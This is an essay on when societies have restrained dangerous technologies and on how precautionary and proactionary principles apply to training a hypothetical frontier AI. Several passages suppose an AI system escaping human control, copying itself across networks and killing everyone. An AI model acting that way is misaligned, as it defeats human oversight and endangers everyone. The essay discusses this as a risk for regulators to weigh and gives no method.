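The most famous case of scientists restraining their own research was also one of the shortest, lasting about seven months. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different organisms. The committee worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. The following February, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the hazard. Researchers could do the riskier experiments only in more secure laboratories or with weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and they agreed not to do a few experiments at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition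 of its grants.

The general pause had lasted about seven months. The health institutes began to relax the rules within a few years, as no harm appeared, and by 1978 bacteria in a Californian laboratory were producing human insulin. The biologists therefore gave up very little. Asilomar is good evidence that a small profession can stop briefly and agree on safeguards, but the biologists always expected to resume, so we can learn little from it about giving up a technology altogether.

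Human reproductive cloning is a better example of a technology that societies have given up. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries made it illegal to clone a person, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Cloning a person would be difficult but probably not impossible, since Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys. Very few people have lost anything because of the bans, since infertile couples have other ways to have children.

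The related norm against editing the genes of future children has held less well. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, another essay by Heninger, mentions the one researcher in China who broke it and was then arrested. Other scientists condemned him, and his experiment did not lead many others to try the same. A norm can survive a breach like this because the damage is limited to a few people.

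### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. Maas estimates that states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, so roughly three-quarters of those efforts produced no weapons or ended in disarmament. South Africa went furthest of these, building six bombs and then dismantling them.

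Governments used more forceful means to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than scientists had used at Asilomar. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Supplier countries controlled exports of uranium enrichment equipment, and the United States put pressure on its allies while promising to defend them. Giving up nuclear weapons may have done some countries serious harm. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. However, Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads and might not have been able to use them.

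All this limited the spread of a technology that already existed. Heninger thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to prevent copying, because copiers know the technology works and can obtain designs and trained people. By his count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. If he is right, limiting proliferation was the harder task, and it has gone better than one would expect.

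### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would put reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Heninger's study of it, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would gain only on the order of $10 billion a year.

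Much of the restraint on solar geoengineering came from scientists. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers on it each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo by publishing a paper, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments were harder to start. Heninger counts two attempts between 2010 and 2023, neither of which went ahead. A Harvard team cancelled a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after protests led by the Indigenous Sami people (Mongabay 2022).

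Frank Biermann, a governance scholar who supported the protest, argues that nobody can know the final effects of dimming the sun across the whole planet until it has been done. Governments seem unwilling to deploy the technology without outdoor tests. Stopping small tests therefore prolongs the lack of evidence that makes deployment look reckless. Heninger judges the technology's risks to be much smaller than those of continued warming, but he relies on the same limited evidence as everyone else.

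The cost so far is probably modest, since most of those trillions would come later in the century. The restraint also looks fragile. According to Semafor, several start-ups have apparently run their own tests, and there are no comprehensive rules to stop them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that people increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy as the climate worsens. The refusal rests on a taboo and the difficulty of getting permits, which may not stop a government that is desperate enough.

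### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while escaping many of their defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria might not affect it either.

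Scientists warned of the danger of mirror cells in the journal *Science* in 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, yet major funding bodies still saw them as an interesting challenge. In December 2024, 38 researchers published a much stronger warning in the same journal, along with a 299-page technical report. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and urged funders not to support such work, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health, note that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

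Researchers who forgo mirror bacteria give up little else. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, knows of no beneficial use for the bacteria, and its *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends continuing research on separate mirror molecules. These could make longer-lasting drugs and can be studied without a living mirror cell. The 38 researchers estimate that the first mirror bacterium is 10 to 30 years away, so the moratorium has not yet had to stop anyone able to make one.

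Some immunologists wanted more evidence. One told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the report needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have also said that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might hide it from the immune system but make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

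In 2026 governments and international bodies took up the matter. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March that the ability to make mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. Laboratories have already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and cheaper methods would allow more people to try. In July the policy institute RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and in September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the problem. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reported that US government documents had begun to mention mirror organisms and that the White House might be preparing restrictions.

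Any such rules will have to draw a line somewhere between a useful mirror molecule and a living mirror cell. The hardest case may be the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, because it could help drug makers but would also be a direct step towards a complete mirror bacterium.

### How much of this was restraint?

Some refusals may only reflect bad economics, though earlier resistance can help make a technology uneconomic. Nuclear power looks like a poor investment in many countries, and an investor who turns it down for that reason is not resisting it. But reactors are expensive partly because people resisted them in the past. Korzekwa points out that they were getting steadily cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Stricter rules and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build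 them cheaply.

Hindsight can also lead people to underestimate how often restraint has happened. Maas argues that historians pay little attention to unbuilt weapons, while they remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed. When a state does turn down a technology, later observers tend to conclude that the technology would never have worked.

Secrecy produces the opposite error, in which a technology is counted as given up while a state is still developing it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty residents. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and a Russian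 president admitted the truth only in 1992. A list of resisted technologies drawn up in 1978 would very likely have included Soviet biological weapons. Today's lists may contain similar mistakes, especially for weapons that a state can develop in ordinary-looking laboratories.

Most of the successes are also fairly recent. AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence mainly concerns pauses of about fifty years, so it helps in judging a hundred-year pause but is much less useful for a thousand-year one. The longest ban on Maas's list is the Tokugawa shoguns' supposed 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. It coincided with a long peace at home and very limited contact with foreign powers, and few governments could count on either now.

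### Do people give up only what they can spare?

Much of the historical record fits the claim by Mechanize's founders that people give up a technology only when they have a substitute. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 while keeping thousands of nuclear ones. Several of the countries that dropped their nuclear weapons programmes had an American promise of protection, which was a kind of substitute.

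Geoengineering and challenge trials fit the claim less well. Nothing else could cool the planet within a few years for a few billion dollars, and no other kind of trial could have tested a vaccine's effectiveness in two months. A defender can reply that no single country or company would have kept most of the benefit. That may be right, but the claim then becomes that restraint fails when a technology gives its developer a large advantage it can keep for itself.

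This narrower claim is harder to refute. Neither collection contains a clear case of a state that faced a dangerous rival, had no protector, knew that a weapon would be decisive, and still declined to build it. Sweden perhaps comes closest. It was neutral, lay near the Soviet Union and had the skills to make a nuclear bomb, but gave up its programme in the 1960s. However, its leaders could reasonably expect Western help in a war.

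The problem with the narrower claim is that people rarely know beforehand which technologies will prove decisive. Heninger notes that policymakers don't know that AI will bring enormous advantages, only that someone is telling them so, as promoters of many other technologies have done. If governments act on what they believe, it may be possible to stop a dangerous technology while its payoff is in doubt, even if it would have proved decisive. Stopping it becomes harder as the payoff becomes obvious.

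### What made restraint possible, and how AI compares

No condition was present in every case, but several recur. The last column of the table gives a judgement about advanced AI as of 2026.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does advanced AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The work needs scarce inputs that outsiders can see | Nuclear weapons | Partly: the largest systems need huge data centres and specialised chips, but finished software is easy to copy |
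| Restraint begins before profits and careers depend on the technology | Cloning, geoengineering, mirror bacteria | No |
| A small group of experts broadly agrees, and funders listen | Recombinant DNA, geoengineering, mirror bacteria | Mostly not: the experts disagree, and private investors supply most of the money |
| The people who can say no do not share in the gains | Nuclear power, challenge trials | Rarely so far |
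| A tolerable substitute exists | Nuclear power, cloning, mirror bacteria | Partly: narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits |
| The public finds the technology frightening or repugnant | Nuclear power, cloning | Partly, and opinion could change quickly |
| One breach does limited harm | Nuclear power, gene editing | Perhaps not |

Of the conditions that make a technology easier to restrain, AI best meets that of having visible inputs. Heninger notes that there are few frontier developers, and that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. Korzekwa is less confident that regulators could tell what the companies were doing. An inspector can recognise a half-built nuclear reactor, but a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Better algorithms could also make the work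 less visible by reducing the computing power required. Heninger expects progress on algorithms to slow sharply under a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere, but no one has tried such a pause.

Maas finds that states have more readily abandoned projects whose payoff was distant and uncertain and which produced nothing to sell along the way. This pattern counts against restraint in AI, where developers can sell each improvement as they make it. They also have a large and growing workforce whose careers depend on the next improvement. The biologists who renounced mirror bacteria, by contrast, had no product, few employees and at least ten years before the bacteria could be made.

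Public fear helps regulators more after an accident, but it is hard to direct. Korzekwa observes that Chernobyl was a strong reason to design reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. He would like people to see building AI in violation of safety rules the way they now see building an unlicensed reactor. That would help enforce good rules, but someone would still have to write them, and AI is much harder to define in law than a reactor.

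The condition about breaches may matter most for existential risk. A policy that stops half of all planned nuclear plants prevents about half the waste they would have produced. But Korzekwa argues that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, norms and regulations as strong as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

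## What does the precautionary principle require when extinction is possible?

If a single failure of a technology could endanger everyone, people have to decide whether to restrain it before there is evidence from an accident. The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding early. But its drafters were thinking of polluted seas and toxic chemicals, and the risk of extinction raises difficulties that matter much less when the risk is from a pesticide.

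### From *Vorsorge* to Wingspread

The principle's German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from a word for caring in advance. West German officials of the 1970s used it to justify pollution controls before there was proof that a particular source had caused a particular harm. Asbestos shows the danger of waiting for proof. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

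The idea soon spread to international agreements. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, trace its first explicit appearance to the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to protect the ozone layer while the damage was still uncertain. Small island states later reasoned the same way about climate change. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that "the proof, we fear, will kill us," and that such states could not wait for conclusive evidence (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

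The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains the most quoted version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a tougher version at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They held that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

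In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", by which people should give more weight to the gloomier forecast when forecasts about a technology conflict. He thought that nobody is entitled to gamble with the existence of humanity. John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who systematically discounts good news will end up with false beliefs. Defenders reply that regulators can act on a cautious assumption without believing it. For example, toxicologists often set a limit for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100, without claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive.

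### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three as adjustable. Together they make a template:

If an activity might cause damage D, and the evidence that it might is at least as good as K, apply remedy R.

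A version becomes stricter if it requires less damage or less evidence, or if its remedy is harsher.

Suppose a company plans to train an AI system far more capable than any that exists. Some researchers argue that the system could escape human control and kill everyone. It might also design drugs and vaccines fast enough to stop a pandemic that current medicine could not. Nobody has a reliable probability for either outcome, and a government must decide whether to allow the training.

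| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy | Advice on training the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | Short of full certainty | Don't let uncertainty delay cost-effective measures | Disagreement among experts is no reason to skip affordable safeguards; whether to train stays open |
| UNESCO, 2005 | Morally unacceptable | Scientifically plausible but uncertain | Act to avoid or reduce the harm | Do something about the danger, though perhaps less than a ban |
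| Wingspread, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof | No training until the company has shown that it is safe enough |
| A strict version that Steel considers | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity | Ban the training or restrict it heavily |

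Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar class the Wingspread version as strong and UNESCO's as moderate, but these labels are rough, because a version can be strict in one part and lenient in another. For example, a rule that required a public hearing at the faintest suspicion of harm would need very little evidence to apply but would impose only a mild remedy. Ahteensuu's *In Dubio Pro Natura?* (2008) argues that people should examine particular versions of the principle instead of debating whether it is sound in general.

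Under the Wingspread version, much depends on what the company has to prove. Nobody could show with certainty that a system is harmless before it exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the principle demands this, since a technology's proponents only have to demonstrate safety to some threshold. For a new drug, regulators have a threshold and a series of trials to test whether the drug meets it. They have no agreed equivalent for an AI system that may be more capable than the people testing it. Still, there is a good reason to place the burden on the company, because a maker has an incentive not to look for dangers if regulators treat its product as safe until someone proves otherwise.

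### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the most influential objection to the strong version. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he wrote that it threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". In the AI example, training the system might cause a catastrophe, so the strict version rules it out. But banning the training might leave a pandemic unstopped, which would also be a catastrophe with a plausible mechanism, so the strict version rules out the ban too. Sunstein thinks people overlook such contradictions because they focus on one threat at a time.

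Critics often add that the weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel calls the two charges together the dilemma objection, which holds that the principle is either empty or incoherent.

The charge of triviality is fairly easy to answer for AI, because people do use uncertainty as a reason to wait. In 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that a proposed California safety bill for advanced AI would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". The legal scholar John McGinnis has argued that governments should postpone regulating AI for existential risk until they know more. Rio's wording rules out ignorance as a sufficient reason for delay, but not McGinnis's other argument, that regulation would sacrifice very large benefits.

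The harder problem is paralysis, in which the principle also rules out precautions because of their own risks. One proposed solution is to require a minimum standard of evidence, so that far-fetched dangers don't count. Steel replies that this fails whenever a precaution's side effects also meet the standard, as the risk of a pandemic surely would.

Another proposal is to apply the principle only to the danger at hand. Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, gives the example of a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation as a precaution against infection. He treats the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria as a separate question. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore a decision's plausible and serious side effects when making it.

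Other defenders argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss a version of this argument in which people may be free to play Russian roulette with their own lives, but not with someone else's, however many chambers the gun has. The company would be doing something like this to everyone on Earth without their consent. Steel objects that a regulation is also an action, so a government that bans a technology is responsible for the harm the ban does. His objection works against governments but much less well against companies, because a company that decides not to train the system imposes no pandemic on anyone. The argument therefore gives developers a reason to hold back even where it doesn't settle whether a government should make them.

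### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, set out to prove that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Sunstein's complaint is that the principle conflicts with itself. Peterson's is that it conflicts with other rules that a rational person would want to keep. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems. In plain words, they are:

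- *Precaution.* If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, prefer the safer one, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- *Trade-offs* (Peterson's name is the Archimedean condition). If a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some appreciable reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
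- *Dominance.* If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
- *Ordering.* A person can rank all the options from better to worse without going round in circles.

Suppose the company could build either of two systems. The larger one is much better at designing medicines but has a 3% chance of killing everyone, while the smaller one has a 2% chance. The trade-off condition implies that for some pair like this, the better medicines exactly offset the extra danger, so a rational person would be indifferent between the two systems. But if one percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precaution condition requires that person always to prefer the smaller system, so the two conditions contradict each other.

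Defenders of the principle usually reject the trade-off condition. Boyer-Kassem argues that people call an outcome catastrophic because ordinary benefits can't make up for it, so nobody who accepts the principle should accept the condition. Steel argues that if people can only rate outcomes as likely or unlikely and good or bad, any claim about how much extra danger exactly offsets a benefit is arbitrary. Boyer-Kassem also criticises Peterson for assuming that people can list all possible outcomes. Precaution may matter most when they can't, as with the refrigerant gases that turned out to destroy ozone.

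Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) shows that some of these replies are insufficient. His generalised proof does not assume dominance or ordering, allows for incomparable outcomes, and requires no exact balance. Besides precaution, it assumes only that in at least one pair of options, the substantially riskier one is acceptable.

This assumption is so modest that the contradiction is almost obvious. A rule that never permits a substantial rise in the chance of catastrophe conflicts with the belief that such a rise is sometimes permissible. The theorem therefore shows what the principle's defenders must accept more than it refutes the principle. They must hold that no benefit, not even a cure for every disease, could justify raising the chance of extinction from 2% to 3%. Some people do believe this about extinction, but it is hard to believe about smaller disasters,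 because the same rule would forbid ever building a dam above a town.

Peterson still allows the precautionary principle a role in deciding what regulators should believe, or which kinds of decision rule they should use. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues defended it against other complaints, including that it is ill-defined and marginalises science.

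### Maximin and regret

Several philosophers have tried to make the principle precise by borrowing a rule from decision theory. Maximin requires people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It makes no use of probabilities, which is convenient when nobody knows them. Here is the AI example with some invented values:

| | System safe, no pandemic | System safe, pandemic | System dangerous, no pandemic | System dangerous, pandemic |
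|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 20 | 20 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Don't train | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Zero means life goes on much as it does now. A safe system, which would stop any pandemic, scores 20. A pandemic that kills a large part of humanity scores −100, and extinction scores −1,000. The worst result of training is −1,000 and that of not training is −100, so the maximin rule selects not training.

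As a general rule, maximin is much too timid. Suppose that one option pays 7 or 6, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first even if the second is 99% certain to pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to decisions that meet four conditions, which he draws from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
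3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, which people buy because they would rather lose a small premium than risk losing their home.

The AI example fails the second condition, because the worst result of not training is −100, a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity, and people care a great deal about avoiding that. Gardiner's rule therefore does not apply. It might apply if doctors could stop the pandemic some other way, perhaps with an AI model that can only design vaccines. The worst result of not training would then be close to zero, and the company would be risking extinction for a gain of 20. Even then, someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing would put the gain far above 20 and say that the condition still fails.

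Steel objects that the four conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, several other rules that often conflict with maximin lead to the same choice, so these cases offer little guidance on what to do when the conditions fail.

Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer a different rule, minimax regret, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Regret is the difference between the result people get and the best result they could have had in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret from training is 1,000, if the system is dangerous and no pandemic comes. The largest regret from not training is 120, if the system would have been safe and would have stopped the pandemic. So this rule also selects not training.

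Now suppose somebody might engineer a virus capable of killing everyone, so that an unstopped pandemic also counts as −1,000. Maximin no longer gives an answer, since the worst outcomes of training and not training are equally bad. Minimax regret now favors training, because the largest regret is 1,020 from not training and 1,000 from training. The difference is the 20 points of ordinary benefits. Minimax regret would still favor training if the deadly virus were a million times less likely than the deadly AI. A rule that ignores probability can't be trusted when both options might end in extinction.

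Stewart draws on the decision theorist Isaac Levi, whose work suggests a way to bring probabilities back without knowing them exactly. The decision-maker first considers every probability estimate that a reasonable person could hold, and discards any option that is not the best under at least one of them. The decision-maker then uses caution to choose among the remaining options.

In the original table, let a be the probability that the system is dangerous, and suppose the chance of a pandemic is 10%. The expected value of training is 20 − 1,020a and that of not training is −10, so training is better if a is below about 2.9%. If reasonable estimates of a range from 1% to 20%, both options remain, and the cautious choice is not to train. If they are all below 1%, only training remains, so caution makes no difference. This seems the most sensible rule so far, though people would argue fiercely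 about which estimates are reasonable.

### Steel's tests

Steel keeps the three-part template and adds tests for how to apply it. He starts from the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, so regulators should avoid decision rules that let uncertainty prevent action. Under his consistency test, the version of the principle they use to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Under his efficiency test, they must prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. Steel illustrates the first test with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle can recommend a pre-emptive war without also recommending against it, the principle can't justify the war.

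In practice, regulators would choose a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose the government's target is to prevent human extinction. If bare possibility counts as evidence, the principle rules out both training the system and banning it, because either might lead to extinction. The government can raise the standard until only one of the dangers meets it. For example, several research groups may have explained in detail how the system could escape control, while nobody has shown that a pandemic would kill everyone and that only this system could prevent it. The government can then consistently stop the training. Under the efficiency test, it must also look for a less burdensome measure that meets the same target, such as a delay until the system's developers pass certain safety tests.

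The advice can change if the government chooses a different target. Suppose it wants to prevent any event that kills a hundred million people. There is excellent evidence that a pandemic could do this, since the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions in a world with less than a quarter of today's population. If there is also good evidence that the new system could stop such a pandemic, the case for training it may now be better than the case against. But if the evidence for the two dangers is about equally good, no standard of evidence separates them, and the principle doesn't settle whether to train the system. Steel's tests eliminate contradictions, but somebody still has to decide how bad an outcome must be before it counts.

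### Can benefits ever outweigh a risk of ruin?

Sunstein attacks the strong version of the precautionary principle but accepts precaution for the worst cases. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and can't assign a probability to it. Under it, regulators should leave a large margin of safety and require less evidence than usual before acting, while choosing the cheapest effective means. Druzin and colleagues point out that some opponents of AI regulation rely on Sunstein's work even though he makes this exception.

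In the AI example, Sunstein's principle would support strict containment of the new system and stockpiles of protective equipment in case of a pandemic. A rich government can do both. But if the only way to protect against one catastrophe is to accept the risk of the other, the principle doesn't determine which risk to accept.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, take a much harder line. They distinguish harm from ruin. Harm is limited, and those who survive it can recover, so people can reasonably weigh it against benefits. Ruin is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. They measure destruction by adding it up over all the time it lasts, so they count extinction, which is permanent, as infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the finite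 benefits of a technology could never make up for the risk.

They also argue that a gamble with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable, but so does the next one. If people keep taking such gambles, the chance of ruin approaches certainty, as it does with a constant yearly risk. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to only a few technologies. They leave nuclear power to ordinary risk management because its harm is comparatively limited, but they want severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which could spread everywhere. What the rule forbids therefore depends heavily on who judges which dangers are global. An AI system that could copy itself across the world's computer networks would probably count as a global danger, and if so, their rule forbids training it even if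 it could produce valuable medicines.

However, the argument from infinity also applies to not training the system. If not training leaves even a tiny chance that a pandemic kills everyone, then it is infinitely bad too, and the argument gives no way to choose between the two options. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that some natural risks are practically zero because life has survived them for over three billion years. That might address natural pandemics, but it doesn't apply to an engineered virus.

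An obvious repair is to drop the infinities and choose whatever makes ruin least likely in the long run. This keeps the argument's sound point that a gambler who keeps staking everything will eventually lose it. But this rule doesn't always favour restraint. If training the system brings a 1% chance of extinction and removes a 2% chance of extinction by pandemic, the rule favours training.

The argument from repetition applies to a habit of taking risks rather than to a single risk. Supporters of the training could reply that this is one gamble, and that a safe and very capable AI would end the series by protecting humanity from later dangers. That would be a good reply if it were true, but every developer can say the same about its next system. If developers keep acting on it, the result is the repeated risk-taking that Taleb and colleagues warn against.

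### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

So far the precautionary principle has been a guide for governments that choose to follow it. But Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the existential risk from AI.

No treaty requires states to act on the risk of extinction from AI, so Druzin and colleagues derive that duty from the precautionary principle. The principle began in environmental law, but states have since applied it to food safety, chemicals and public health, and Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is a general principle of international law. They believe AI satisfies its condition of serious or irreversible damage, because many experts fear that AI could cause extinction. Other experts disagree, but under the principle a lack of certainty doesn't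 excuse inaction, so they argue that states must act. People can then bring complaints under human rights law, since international courts already hear cases about the right to life.

The principle's legal status is less settled than this suggests, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said the principle still had no authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had yet ruled authoritatively that it was general or customary law. Courts that deal with the sea have been more sympathetic. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach customary law, and held that states must take precautions over seabed mining when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

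Even if the principle is binding, scientific disagreement alone doesn't create a duty to regulate. Rio's wording only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A government could accept this and still decline to act because a measure would be ineffective or would cost too much. Rio itself covers only cost-effective measures.

Druzin and colleagues try to close this gap with the duty of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable care that activities under their control don't do serious damage. This is a better foundation. The seabed judges linked it to precaution, and in *Tătar v. Romania* the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania for failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and inform the public. But both cases involved identifiable industrial operations and familiar kinds of damage, and the duty is harder to apply to an AI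 system that nobody has built.

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which more than a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This shows that many qualified people are worried, and a court might well accept it as a plausible indication of risk. But before a court could say what a state had failed to do, it would also need some idea of which systems are dangerous and which regulations would help, and the survey doesn't provide that.

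When experts disagree, due diligence most clearly requires states to investigate, inform and cooperate. In 2001, in a dispute about a British nuclear fuel plant, the Law of the Sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. By analogy, the government in the AI example would have to examine the company's plans carefully and share what it learned with other states. It would probably breach its duty if it ignored the danger altogether, but it wouldn't necessarily have to stop the training.

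Druzin and colleagues want the law to go further and keep AI products off the market until their makers fully understand the possible harms, including any existential threat. They concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift it in 2010, in a case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. A rule that applies only when a product reaches the market might also come too late, because a sufficiently dangerous system could cause harm while the company was still training or testing it.

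The right to life does not resolve the conflict between the two dangers either, because the people a pandemic would kill have that right as much as the people an AI system would kill. A state that banned the system could face a complaint from the families of pandemic victims, and the court would have to compare the same uncertain risks as the government did.

The law gives firmer support to states that have already decided to act. WTO judges have ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, and the European Union's courts have upheld restrictions based on inconclusive studies. A state accused of breaking trade rules by halting the training of advanced AI could cite those rulings in its defence.

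## What does the proactionary principle require, and does it cover irreversible harm?

Max More's proactionary principle moves the burden of proof from the developer to whoever wants to restrict a technology. He developed it from discussions at a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that he chaired.

### More's ten components

The first public draft, More's *The Proactionary Principle*, had seven parts. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), dated 29 July, is more detailed. More announces nine components in it but lists ten:

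1. *Freedom to innovate.* This freedom is valuable to humanity, so anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. *Objectivity.* Decision-makers should follow an explicit procedure, rely on science instead of emotion, disclose how they make their forecasts and consult disinterested experts.
3. *Comprehensiveness.* They should consider all reasonable options, including doing nothing. They should also estimate what people lose by abandoning a technology and what risks the substitutes bring.
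4. *Openness.* They should take account of everyone who might be affected and let them contribute.
5. *Simplicity.* Their methods should be no more complex than necessary.
6. *Triage.* Known and proven threats to health and the environment come before hypothetical ones.
7. *Symmetrical treatment.* Technological risks get the same treatment as natural ones, and the benefits of technology count in full.
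8. *Proportionality.* Restrictions deserve consideration only if the possible harm is both significantly likely and severe. If the activity has benefits too, decision-makers should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it.
9. *Prioritisation.* Human life comes before other species, and immediate threats before distant ones. Decision-makers should choose the measure with the highest expected value, favouring action against more certain threats and against irreversible or persistent effects.
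10. *Renew and refresh.* Every decision should come with a trigger for reviewing it once conditions may have changed.

Some of this advice is good whatever one thinks about the burden of proof. For example, More (2006) recommends that companies and agencies appoint a devil's advocate to prepare the case against any major decision, and he says almost nobody does this.

In November 2005, More (2005) posted an almost final draft to the institute's mailing list. He corrected the count to ten, although the ten components had changed slightly. He merged triage into prioritisation and added a component called "Respect Tradeoffs", under which people with different values should be able to make their own trade-offs where feasible. He also asked decision-makers to consider how a technology would interact with other factors.

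### Six complaints about precaution

More makes six complaints about the precautionary principle. He argues that its users assume the worst case, neglect established dangers such as infection and hunger, and take for granted that regulation does no harm. They ignore the benefits of technology and favour nature over humanity. They shift the burden of proof unfairly, and they abandon the common law, under which people's liability for the injuries they cause is proportional to how foreseeable the risk was.

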